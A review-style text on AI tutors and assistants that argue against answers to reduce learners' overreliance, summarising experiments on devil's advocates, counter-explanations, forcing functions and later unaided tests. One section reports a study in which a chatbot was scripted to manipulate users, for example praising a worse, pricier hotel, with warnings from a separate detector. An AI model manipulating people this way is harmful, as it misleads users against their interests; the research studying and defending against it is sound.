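After giving an answer, a tutor can argue against it. Suppose a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. If the tutor wrongly says the pen costs 20 cents, it might then object that the two would come to $2.40. This helps learners who would not have thought of the objection themselves. But the tutor can also raise bad objections. If it correctly says 10 cents, it might object that $2 and 10 cents make only $2.10. A learner who accepts this, forgetting that the notebook costs $2.10, gives up a right answer.

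### What the AI attacks

The AI can argue against its own recommendation, so a learner who reads that an argument is sound also reads why it might not be. It can argue against the learner's view, so the learner has to state one first. In a group, it can wait until members begin to agree and then argue against the emerging consensus. Some tools argue against a text by someone else, such as a newspaper column.

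If the AI argues against every answer instead of just showing its own verdict, it also challenges the mistakes it shares with the learner. Those mistakes went unchallenged in the earlier face-matching experiment.

An AI playing *devil's advocate* objects to whatever the learner says. Because it objects to right and wrong answers alike, the learner can't tell from the presence of an objection whether an answer is right, and has to judge the objection's content. A *balanced case* gives reasons for and against each option, much like a contrastive explanation, but leaves the learner to decide which option wins.

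### Three roles for one AI

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, compared these approaches with ordinary advice. They asked 140 online participants to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Participants chose a category, saw the AI's help and then gave a final answer. The AI helped in one of three ways:

- As a recommender, it named a category and highlighted the words for and against it.
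- As an analyser, it highlighted the words for and against every category and marked two categories as likely, without choosing between them.
- As a devil's advocate, it highlighted only the words that counted against the participant's choice and marked another category to consider. It did this even when it agreed with the participant.

People in a pilot study got about 80% of the items right. Half of the conditions used an AI that was right on 90% of the items, and the other half used one that was right on 65%. Participants saw on screen which AI they had.

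When the AI was less accurate, both the devil's advocate and the balanced case led to less overreliance than recommendations did. When it was more accurate, the devil's advocate led to less overreliance than the balanced case. But the devil's advocate raised underreliance at both levels of accuracy, probably because it made people doubt answers that they and the AI had both got right.

Plain recommendations led to the highest overall accuracy with the stronger AI. With the weaker AI, the balanced case had the highest average accuracy, but it was significantly better only than the devil's advocate. Participants were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate, regardless of how accurate the AI was.

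Two details of the measurement limit what these results show. Ma and colleagues counted any wrong final answer as overreliance when the AI was also wrong, even if the participant had chosen a category the AI did not favour. With the stronger AI, only two of the 20 items could reveal overreliance.

The experiment also used an older kind of AI, a small text classifier that could highlight words but not write an argument. Highlighted words give a reader much less to assess than a written objection does. The rise in underreliance seems the result most likely to hold for newer systems, because it follows from attacking right answers as often as wrong ones.

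### Objecting only when trust is high

If constant objections make people doubt good answers, the AI could object only when people are too trusting. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms and with graduates answering school science questions. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and answered again. Then they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

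Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they then accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then added counter-explanations, in which GPT-4o gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong without fully rejecting it. One group saw them only after rating their trust at 9 or 10, another saw them on every problem, and a third never saw them. Showing them only at high trust reduced overreliance at those moments by 10–23%, depending on the task, compared with never showing them. Decisions also became more accurate, so people were not simply rejecting the AI's answers indiscriminately.

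Showing counter-explanations every time helped less. When the AI overstated its confidence, highly trusting people did worse if they always saw counter-explanations than if they never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine counter-explanations less closely when they see them every time.

That is plausible, but the comparison is not quite fair, because reading objections can change how much people trust the AI. People who still gave it a 9 or 10 after a series of objections may have been unusually trusting to begin with. Across all problems where the person and the AI initially disagreed, the selective version still helped in nearly every case, but by a smaller amount.

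The content of the objections may not explain the whole benefit. In another experiment on the science questions, highly trusting people saw no objection but had to wait ten seconds before giving their final answer. This also reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

The last experiment replaced the simulated AI with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model worked through each question ten times, and its most frequent answer became its recommendation. When trust was high, the system showed the reasoning from an attempt that reached the other answer, if there was one. When trust was low, it showed reasoning that supported the recommendation. Overreliance at high trust was 42.4%, compared with 56.4% in a group that saw no reasoning.

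Unlike a devil's advocate, this version showed an objection only when the model's ten attempts conflicted, so seeing one was a clue that the answer was less certain.

A tutor would struggle to copy the trust trigger because it relied on participants reporting their trust after each problem. The researchers also tried to infer trust from the interaction, but none of their methods was good at spotting very high or very low trust. Participants were also told the right answer every time, which kept their trust tied to how accurate the AI had been. Learners judging arguments about public policy rarely get that kind of feedback.

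### Critiques beside suggestions and opinion pieces

Some tools show objections next to the material and let people use them as they like. In *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), 24 people used an AI to help shortlist either charities for grants or films for a family evening. The AI suggested criteria, such as how specific a charity's proposal was. Half the participants also saw a "provocation" of up to two sentences with each criterion, for example that a detailed proposal does not guarantee success.

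Participants thinking aloud gave many examples of provocations that had made them reconsider. One had not considered that a new charity has no record of past performance. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how varied their shortlists were, how often they voiced reflections or how reflective they rated themselves overall.

However, people who saw provocations agreed less that they had considered that the AI might be wrong (3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.1), and agreed more that the system "provides security". They may have felt that the AI had done the checking for them. But the researchers tested each question separately, and with 30 questions on reflection alone, one or two would probably differ by chance. The result is a reason to test whether provocations cause false reassurance, but it doesn't show that they do.

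The interviews also suggest that people soon learn to skip weak objections. One participant was used to ignoring "fluff" warnings, and another who knew the subject said the provocations only reflected what they already thought.

*ArguMentor* (Pitre and Luther, 2024) is a tool for reading opinion pieces that highlights the writer's claims and shows a counterargument beside each one. Readers can also debate with a chatbot. Twenty-four people read one article without the tool and then a different one with it. After each article, they wrote down as many claims and counterarguments as they could from memory.

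Participants wrote considerably more counterarguments after using the tool, but about the same number per minute. Their counterarguments also seemed better. Three experienced debaters compared 48 pairs of counterarguments, with one from each condition, and all three agreed on 35 pairs. In 71% of those, they preferred the counterargument written after using the tool.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement was learning. Everyone used the tool second, after practising the exercise once. They had also just read counterarguments to the article they were asked about, so some of the gain may come from remembering those. Pitre and Luther say that most people added their own details rather than repeating the AI's points, but acknowledge they can't tell whether the tool changed the readers themselves. It would have been better to test people on a new article without the tool.

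Readers seldom chose the debate chatbot, the feature that would have made them argue. They spent less than a tenth of their time on the chatbot and the question-answering tool, and some said these took too long to use.

### Objecting to a group

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues directly compared two of the targets. In their experiment, 350 people in 120 small groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction and then saw one from an AI model called RiskComp. The group then discussed the case, and the majority's final prediction became its decision.

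In most groups, a second AI, running on GPT-3.5, joined the discussion as devil's advocate. It challenged either RiskComp's prediction or the view most members started with. It either asked three short questions at the beginning or replied throughout. A control group had no devil's advocate.

Only one of the four versions, the one that argued against RiskComp throughout the discussion, made groups significantly more accurate than the control group. The gain was small (0.135 standard deviations, p = 0.047), and with four versions tested, a p-value that close to the significance threshold is weak evidence. No version significantly reduced reliance on RiskComp's wrong predictions, and arguing against the majority had no clear effect on accuracy or reliance.

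The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with few previous crimes, and it did badly on such cases. One group's devil's advocate asked whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants. This was the right question, but it was of little use because the group could not answer it. The practice cases had not included any Black defendants with few previous crimes.

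Groups with the most successful version talked longer but rated their own performance lowest. They also found their teammates' information less useful than the control group did (3.8 versus 4.4 out of 5). Some of the irritation came from GPT-3.5's limits, since it repeated arguments and asked about facts that were not in the case file.

A newer model has done better in a related task. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three chose the best of three job candidates. Each member had information the others lacked, and the group could identify the right candidate only by sharing it. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat without knowing the right answer. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative when people agreed too quickly.

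All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of the groups with GPT-5's help and 32.6% of those without. This is a large improvement, but the experiment does not show how much of it came from the devil's advocate, because the groups with GPT-5's help also received summaries and prompts.

A group also counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. Groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to agree unanimously on a candidate, right or wrong, and exchanged about 60% more messages of agreement. Some of the improvement may have come from a dissenting member going along with the others rather than from better judgement, though groups with a shared GPT-5 facilitator revealed more of the information that mattered.

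None of these experiments used a model released in 2026. A stronger model should repeat itself less and find more relevant objections, but it could also make a weak objection sound more convincing.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

Groups used devil's advocates long before AI could take the role. In 2001, Nemeth and colleagues compared people assigned to argue a position with people who believed what they were saying. Chiang and colleagues summarise this research as showing that dissent is most powerful when it is sincere, and that role-playing does not easily reproduce the effect. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) adds that people who play devil's advocate risk being less accepted by their group.

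Giving the role to an AI means that nobody has to risk becoming unpopular, but a group can still dismiss the objections as part of the role. The groups in Chiang and colleagues' experiment could do this because they knew that the AI's job was to object. Sincere dissent carries information that assigned dissent lacks, because somebody has looked at the case and come to a different conclusion.

An AI could object only when a separate check of the argument has found a fault. That would probably help with the decision at hand, but the learner could do well by assuming that every objection is right, without reading it. To train judgement, the tutor also has to raise objections that fail, so that the learner has to work out which ones are sound.

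### Accepting the objection instead

The main weakness of all these designs is that learners can accept the AI's objection as uncritically as they would have accepted its first answer, which would leave them just as reliant on the AI.

Evidence suggests that AI objections change minds whichever side they take. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people in Japan about two moral dilemmas. In one, pulling a switch would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. In the other, pushing a man off a footbridge would stop the trolley. The researchers had prepared GPT-4o arguments for both sides of each dilemma, and participants read aloud the one that opposed the answer they had just given.

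About a third of the participants reversed their judgement (32% in the switch dilemma and 37% in the footbridge dilemma). People who had found the judgement difficult were more likely to reverse it, but general trust in AI made no detectable difference. People who say they don't trust AI may therefore still change their judgement in response to a fluent objection.

This result shows why a change of mind is a poor measure of critical thinking. The dilemmas have no agreed answers, and a good argument is a reason to reconsider, so the third who changed their minds were not necessarily following the objections blindly. Some participants might also have changed their minds if the experimenter had asked again, or if a person had written the argument, but the experiment had no comparison groups to test either possibility.

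People can sometimes tell correct objections from wrong ones. In the face-matching experiment, they accepted far more of the AI's correct contradictions than of its wrong ones. But they could check each contradiction against two photographs, and the AI gave no argument to persuade them.

To find out whether learners have shifted their reliance from the AI's arguments to its objections, researchers would have to use both sound and unsound objections. Suppose a learner accepts 90% of sound arguments and 60% of flawed ones, but drops any argument that the AI attacks. If the AI attacks only the flawed arguments, overreliance (accepting flawed arguments) falls from 60% to zero and underreliance (rejecting sound ones) stays at 10%, so the learner appears to have excellent judgement. If the AI attacks every argument, the same behaviour raises underreliance to 100%.

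A better test would include at least these three combinations:

| Argument | AI's objection | What a careful learner concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed: towns with more libraries have less crime, so libraries reduce crime | Richer towns may have both | The objection succeeds and the argument fails |
| Flawed: the same argument | Libraries are expensive to run | The objection misses the point, but the argument still fails |
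| Sound: a large randomised trial shows that a drug works | The patients who took the drug may have been healthier to begin with | The objection fails and the argument stands |

A learner who follows every objection would reject all three arguments and be right about two of them. Researchers therefore need to ask learners for a separate verdict on each objection. The shares of good and bad objections that learners accept would give a second d′, which measures how well they tell the two apart. If a design reduced overreliance on the arguments but left this second d′ near zero, learners would have shifted their reliance from the arguments to the objections.

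None of the experiments above ran this test. The closest evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who found more underreliance with their devil's advocate. Whenever a participant's first answer was right, the devil's advocate still argued against it, and some participants probably gave in. But the published measure also includes people who kept a wrong first answer, so it cannot show how many gave up a right one.

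### Who should write the objection

An AI can usually raise a wider range of objections than a learner can, including ones based on ideas the learner has never encountered. Reading an objection also takes less effort than writing one. But learners who read the AI's objections don't practise finding the faults themselves, and they practise judging the objections only if the tutor asks them to.

In *Breaking Barriers or Building Dependency?*, Zhang, Sun and An (2025) studied 22 students in a design history course who took part in three debates with ChatGPT's help. The chatbot gave beginners a starting point and made them less anxious, but it also gave them more material than they could handle, and some came to depend on it. The study had no debates without AI for comparison, so it can't show whether the students would have learned to argue better without ChatGPT.

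The closest thing to a direct comparison is Han and Martelaro's *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026). They asked 45 design students to improve a website on which residents report potholes and other local problems. After a first draft, one group reflected on their work. A second group read steps for thinking about how different people might object to it. For the third group, GPT-4.1 wrote eight objections from the point of view of residents, city staff and others. The researchers based the steps on the AI's instructions, so the second and third groups worked from the same method.

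Students in both groups reported reconsidering more and made more improvements than those who only reflected. The AI raised more conflicting points of view than the written steps did, and the students who used it came up with more new ideas and discarded more. This supports the claim that AI objections are broader.

The experiment does not show which method trains better judgement. The students with written steps read them and thought aloud, but they did not have to write objections. The researchers could not measure overreliance because a website design has no right answer. They also did not test the students on a new task. With about 15 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, which is much larger than most teaching methods produce.

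A direct test would need four groups working on the same mixture of sound and flawed AI arguments for the same length of time:

1. Learners in the first group write the strongest objection they can and then say whether it succeeds.
2. Each learner in the second group reads the objections that one member of the first group wrote, and judges them.
3. The third group reads and judges AI-written objections, some good and some bad.
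4. The fourth group judges the arguments without any objections.

Comparing the second group with the first would separate the effect of writing an objection from the effect of having one to think about. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether objections from an AI teach more than objections from other learners. At the end, everyone would take a test without help, in which they give a verdict on each of several new arguments and name its weakest step. The researchers would need about 175 learners per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups.

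## What the extra effort costs and when it is wasted

Writing an objection takes longer than reading one, and both take longer than accepting the AI's answer. In the data science course, selective students who wrote reasons spent about 22 seconds more on each suggestion than those who only clicked. The extra time is worthwhile if it helps learners catch errors now or judge better later. In some experiments, though, researchers detected neither benefit from the extra work.

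### Why people check some answers and not others

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that failing to check an AI is closer to a choice than a fixed habit. People weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain, mostly without being aware of it, and accept the AI's answer when checking doesn't seem worthwhile. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the answer much easier than working it out alone.

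Five studies tested the account with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people overrelied equally whether or not the AI explained its answer. In harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, and explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them more money. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for hard mazes.

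The researchers set the effort required and the rewards in advance, so the results could have contradicted the account. Mazes are an easy test of the account, however, because anyone can see whether a path runs into a wall. Checking an explanation of an argument can take as much effort as judging the argument. Vasconcelos and colleagues say this is true of reading-comprehension questions, and think it is why explanations often fail to help. Explanations did help in the LSAT experiment, perhaps because the questions were hard.

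The account also predicts that people will check a good tutor less often. The expected benefit of a check is roughly the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that the check reveals the error, times the value of a correct answer. If the AI's error rate falls from 50% to 7%, the benefit falls to about a seventh of what it was. A student who only wants to finish the homework may reasonably stop checking, but a teacher still wants the student to check for the practice.

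Tutoring designs change different parts of this calculation. A 30-second wait removes most of the time a learner would save by accepting an answer at once, but doesn't make checking easier. Payment and feedback, which Shaw and Nave gave some participants, make a correct answer more valuable.

### When forcing helps with the decision at hand

Forcing people to think can help them when the AI is wrong and hurt them when it is right. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *g* the gain in people's accuracy on items where the AI is wrong, and *l* the loss on items where it is right. Forcing then changes overall accuracy by

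(1 − p)g − pl

which is positive only while

p < g / (g + l)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. If the AI is right more often than that, forcing causes more mistakes than it prevents.

In the 2021 meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, *g* was 0.19 and *l* was about 0.05 for the choice of ingredient to remove, so the break-even accuracy is 0.19/0.24, or about 79%. For the full decision, which also included choosing a replacement, *g* was 0.06 and *l* was about 0.05. The break-even accuracy is then about 56%, well below the AI's actual accuracy of 75%.

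| AI accuracy | Change in correct ingredient choices | Change in correct full decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +7 points | +1 point |
| 75% (as tested) | +1 point | −2 points |
| 93% | −3 points | −4 points |
| 99% | −5 points | −5 points |

All the rows except the second assume that *g* and *l* stay the same as the AI improves, which is unlikely. A better AI may make subtler mistakes, which would reduce *g*, and may give clearer reasons for its right answers, which would reduce *l*. The estimates are also imprecise. Because of rounding in the published averages alone, the break-even for the ingredient choice could be anywhere from 75% to 84%, and the loss on correct suggestions is small enough to be due to chance. If the true loss is zero, forcing improves accuracy as long as the AI makes some mistakes.

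In the data science course, writing reasons cut acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points without reducing acceptance of sound ones. If that holds, the exercise has no break-even point, because a more accurate AI makes it less useful but never harmful to accuracy. With 7% of suggestions flawed, writing reasons would prevent about one mistake in every 60 suggestions. At 22 extra seconds per suggestion, that is about 22 minutes for each mistake prevented. A student would gladly spend that long to keep an invented reference out of a thesis, but probably not to move a misplaced paragraph.

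An experiment with trainee teachers also found that deciding before seeing the AI's advice helped mostly when the AI was wrong. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) compared people who chose and justified a teaching plan before seeing the AI's recommendation with those who saw the recommendation first. Those who chose first were less likely to repeat a misleading recommendation, both in their final plan and in their reasons for it.

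### Why training needs a different calculation

The formula covers only decisions that people make with the AI's help, but the benefits of training come later. Suppose a student judges 20 arguments from a tutor that is right 93% of the time, and forcing lowers the student's accuracy by 3.3 points, the unrounded figure for ingredient choices. The student then makes about two-thirds of an extra mistake on average. If the practice also raises the student's unaided accuracy by 2 points, the student makes up for that loss after judging 33 more arguments alone. If it doesn't raise unaided accuracy, the extra time and mistakes are wasted.

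A teacher can also choose how many flawed arguments to include in an exercise. If half are flawed, as in the first row of the table, forcing might improve accuracy even during practice. Mistakes also matter less in an exercise than in a hospital. So a design that works poorly for making decisions with an accurate AI could still teach well, but only testing learners without the AI can show whether it does.

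### Warnings with and without a written reply

In a study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, warnings about a manipulative chatbot significantly reduced compliance with its manipulative advice only when people did not have to reply to the warnings in writing. The researchers had expected the warnings to work best when people had to write a reply.

The warnings came from AI Watchdog, a cartoon dog beside the chat window. When a separate language model detected a manipulative tactic, the dog barked, named the tactic and asked a question about the message. Some people could dismiss the question, while others had to type a response before continuing, though any text was accepted.

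In the clearest example, brand bias, the chatbot praised a hotel that had lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative. Half of the people who got no warnings chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got warnings they could dismiss.

The published averages and spreads give a rough 95% interval for the effect of adding a required reply to the warning. It runs from about 1 point less compliance to about 20 points more. This kind of writing is therefore unlikely to have a large benefit.

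The number of interruptions may have been part of the problem. The two conversations contained 28 chatbot messages, 10 of which the researchers had scripted to be manipulative. The detector's average error rates imply that people in the written-reply group had to respond to about 13 alerts, about four of them for messages scripted as neutral. After answering a warning about a harmless restaurant tip, people have less reason to take the next warning seriously.

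Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing took attention people needed to examine the message, or that people used their replies to justify what they already wanted to do. They did not measure attention or effort, so both explanations are guesses. They also reported compliance only for manipulative recommendations, so the warnings may have made people warier of all advice.

Forcing also failed in a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants (Vejandla and colleagues, cited in Poonsiriwong and colleagues). Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in Need for Cognition.

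An earlier experiment suggests that changing what the AI shows may help more. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), participants read eight summaries of calls to a crisis hotline, each about a man having a mental health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or contact the police. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion. When a biased AI gave descriptive flags instead of recommendations, people's decisions stayed unbiased without a forcing step. A tutor could similarly mark a sentence that needs checking and let the learner judge it.

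### How learners waste the effort

A required text box slows students down when they accept an answer, but it doesn't make the answer easier to check. The quickest way to get past the box is to type a phrase that fits any answer, such as "worth adding". Students also pretend to engage in ordinary classrooms. *Development of a self-report instrument for measuring in-class student engagement* (2018), from two institutions that teach pharmacy, found that this was a significant and unrecognised problem.

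Such token effort is hard to detect. Fischer and Schraffenberger point out in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* that researchers have no simple way to measure how much people think while making a decision with a machine's help. They propose a questionnaire, but a student who pretends to do an exercise can also fake the answers.

People also stop paying attention to steps they see every time. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that repeated security warnings lose their effect, although varying their appearance slows the decline. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing may even make people more likely to follow a machine, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

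The timing of a step also matters. In a brain-imaging study that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, warnings that interrupted another task competed with it for attention, and people tended to disregard them. They did so much less often when the same warning appeared at a better moment. A tutor should therefore let learners finish reading an argument before asking what is wrong with it.

Even careful effort does little for learners who lack the relevant knowledge. On the meals where the AI was wrong, people without AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time. If a forcing design had made people ignore every wrong suggestion, they would probably have done about as well, 41 points better than with plain explanations. The actual designs achieved 19 of those points. People without AI got the full decision right only 18% of the time, so most people would still have been wrong if they had ignored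 the AI.

Medical studies also have mixed results. According to the *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, mental health professionals diagnosed written cases of childhood bipolar disorder more accurately after training in common thinking errors and how to avoid them. But training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors on computer-based cases. The professionals may have had more knowledge to draw on, though the two studies also differed in other ways. In another study, a checklist did improve students' diagnoses.

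### When learners dislike the work

Learners may think an exercise has failed because it felt difficult. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues tested this in physics classes at Harvard in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019). Students had complained of learning less in active classes, and the researchers decided to take the complaint at face value, as they explain in TheScienceBreaker's *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*

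The researchers randomly split the students into two groups. For one class, the first group had active teaching and the second had a lecture on the same material. For the next class, on a new topic, the groups swapped. After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a 12-question test. The students felt they had learned more from the lectures, but they scored higher after the active classes.

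The researchers' explanation, quoted by Boise State University, is that students at first take the extra effort as a sign that they are learning badly. Teachers could warn students about this in advance. The Teaching Professor reports that 14 of the 17 students interviewed said seeing the results would affect how they studied, although students do not always follow through.

Other studies of active teaching have found different reactions:

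- In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they had learned more from the active sessions. The study suggests that more advanced students may be better judges of their own learning.
- In an experiment with statistics workshops, Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, found that an active version improved knowledge and confidence but not satisfaction. Only 39 students completed the questionnaire.
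- *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. It links this difference to how well instructors guided the activities.

Students may dislike an exercise because it demands useful effort or because it is poorly taught, and a low rating doesn't show which. Their specific complaints are more informative. A student who complains about having to read a trial's methods three times is describing work the exercise is supposed to involve, while one who complains about having to justify accepting a spelling correction has found a fault in the design.

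Test scores are an even better guide. If learners dislike an exercise but do better on an unaided test, the teacher should probably keep it and explain why it feels hard. If their scores don't improve, their complaint may be justified.

A useful design loses much of its value if learners avoid it. In the psychotherapy course, students mostly skipped the optional reflection on particular remarks. But effort doesn't have to be unpleasant. Participants found the Socratic fence tutor less frustrating than reading explanations, and those in the meal experiment rated the forcing designs only slightly lower than plain explanations.

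### Asking for effort only some of the time

If constant forcing wears people out, a tutor could change its support from one item to the next. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with people who had to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. The AI was right a little under three-quarters of the time. For each question, the software chose one of four kinds of support:

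- no help from the AI
- an explanation without a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation.

An algorithm used data from 142 earlier participants to learn which support worked best in different situations, based on factors such as a person's Need for Cognition and their record on similar questions. One version was optimised for correct decisions with the AI present, and another for correct answers on later questions without it.

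In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants were more accurate with the version that aimed for correct decisions than when they were always shown a recommendation with an explanation. Some groups also did better than the AI alone. In the first experiment, people high in Need for Cognition reached 75% accuracy with this version, compared with 71% for the AI.

The version that aimed for learning was less successful. In the first experiment, people low in Need for Cognition did better on later questions with it than with the version that aimed for immediate accuracy, but the second experiment did not confirm this.

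The gains in accuracy depended on information about when the AI was wrong, which a real tutor would not have. The software often withheld the AI's help in those cases. Since there were only two options, it could have recommended the other one instead. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the experiment was unrealistic.

Their results also show that overreliance during practice can be a poor indicator of learning. In the second experiment, people low in Need for Cognition learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations, but they also overrelied more. When the AI was wrong, its explanation was still true but did not help with the choice. For example, if the exercises were for someone who wanted to become more flexible, the AI might explain that running allows the most intense exercise that person can manage. A participant could learn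 something about running and still choose the wrong exercises.

To apply the break-even formula to each item, a real tutor would have to estimate how likely each of its answers is to be right. With a break-even of 79%, it would ask for a check on an answer it rated 60% likely to be right, but not on one it rated 95% likely. This would save effort and might improve decisions. As training, however, it would give learners no practice with mistakes in answers the tutor rated as likely to be right, and they would learn to assume that any answer without a check was safe to accept.

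Srinivasan and Thomason avoided this by showing objections when people's trust in the AI was high, but people had to keep reporting their trust. A simpler option is to pick arguments at random, for example by asking for a full objection to four out of 20 arguments and only a verdict on the rest. Learners could not treat the request as a hint that the argument was flawed, and they would have more time to make each objection specific. None of these experiments compared random selection with forcing on every item.

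Steps that take less effort may sometimes be enough. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people classified tissue samples with help from an AI that was wrong about some of them, then classified more without it. Warning people that AI can make mistakes reduced how much of the AI's bias they picked up.

The account by Vasconcelos and colleagues also suggests making checks easier, for example by linking each reference to its source so that learners can see in ten seconds whether it exists. Finding the source is part of the skill, though, so a teacher could provide links only in the first few exercises.

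## Whether the skill lasts when the AI is gone

Suppose a tutor requires a student to write a reason before accepting an AI's suggestion. Unable to think of one, she looks up the reference the AI cited and finds that it doesn't exist, so the exercise prevents a mistake. A month later she reads another AI argument without having to write a reason. We can't tell from her earlier success whether she will look up the reference this time.

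A learner's overreliance on AI can fall during a tutoring session for reasons that no longer apply once the tutor is gone. The tutor may have prompted doubts that she would otherwise need to raise herself. She may also have noticed that half of the suggestions were bad and become suspicious, but only for the rest of that session.

Most of the experiments described so far ended with the session. Tao and colleagues, who got the best result for written reasons, gave no later test. Asher and colleagues and Bastani and colleagues did test people without the AI, but on mathematics problems, not on judging arguments.

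### A trial that could show learning

In a convincing trial, learners would first judge a mixture of sound and flawed arguments without help. Researchers would then assign them at random to different kinds of practice. Afterwards, everyone would take an unaided test on new arguments, because learners who remember that an argument was flawed can reject it again without thinking. A second unaided test some weeks later, again with new arguments, would show how much of the skill had lasted.

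Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a trial of this kind for people who check factual claims, with four groups:

- The first group sees the AI's verdict and explanation straight away.
- The second sees the evidence and has to record a judgement before the same verdict appears, which is a commit-first design.
- The third practises on similar claims without AI.
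- The fourth spends the same time on something unrelated.

Trattner defines the *epistemic transfer effect* as the difference between two groups' scores on the delayed unaided test, and the *tool-removal cost* as the difference between scores with and without the tool immediately after practice, with learners randomly assigned to have the tool or not.

Suppose learners who practised with a tutor judge 80% of arguments correctly with its help and 62% without it on the same day. The 18-point drop measures how much the tutor was contributing, and doesn't mean that anyone has lost a skill. A month later, these learners score 60% alone, while people who practised without AI score 65% and people who did something unrelated score 55%. The transfer effect is then +5 points against no practice and −5 points against ordinary practice, so the tutor taught the learners something, but less than practice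 without AI would have.

Such a trial has to recruit extra learners because some will not return for the delayed test. If 27% drop out, as happened in the month-long study below, researchers would have to start with about 240 learners per group to finish with 175, or about 960 across all four groups.

A search of research preprints found no 2026 trial that used a forcing function or written objections and later tested learners without AI. Such a trial is probably feasible. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes a trial of a lesson on writing prompts that help with learning, given in an introductory programming course. Students took a pretest in week 1, were randomly assigned in week 8 and took an immediate post-test. About six weeks later, they could answer a further test question for extra credit, on paper, in a supervised exam without AI. A course in criticising arguments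 could use the same timetable.

### A month of conversations about fake news

The closest existing study followed people for four weeks, but the AI in it was trying to persuade them. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, recruited 105 people online, of whom 67 completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks. The sessions took place at the start, after two weeks and after four. In each one, participants went through the same steps:

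1. They judged four news items alone, each a headline with a picture. Two were real, and an AI had generated the other two.
2. They discussed each item with a chatbot (GPT-4o with web search) for up to nine rounds, then judged it again.
3. They judged new items without the chatbot.

The chatbot agreed with participants who were right, and when they were wrong, it acknowledged their reasoning, presented evidence and argued for the right answer. Participants did not have to write an objection. While preparing the materials, the researchers had removed the six items that the AI got wrong, so agreeing with the chatbot was a good policy. People changed their minds in 81% of the conversations they began with a wrong answer.

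Participants' accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points when they used the chatbot. When they then judged new items without it, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in the first session. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items. The published trend implies that accuracy on fake items fell by about 26 points over the month, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. Participants accepted more of the fake items but no more of the real ones, which in signal detection terms means they became worse at telling the two apart and more inclined to accept items overall.

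The result is alarming, but the study had no group that judged the news without AI for a month. Such a group might also have grown bored or careless by the third session. The judgements made at the start of each session are more reassuring. In week 4, two weeks after the previous conversation, accuracy was 6.8 points lower than in week 0, but the difference could be chance (the 95% interval runs from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher). Rani and colleagues suggest that fatigue or short-term dependence caused some of the decline just after using the chatbot, and that participants partly recovered between sessions.

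The same interval is consistent with at most a small improvement. Three sessions of hearing good evidence about news items did not noticeably help people judge new ones. Some participants thought the sessions had helped. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 as initially sceptical but increasingly confident in the AI, including one who said in week 4 that it had taught them to cross-check sources. Another participant admitted being "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories.

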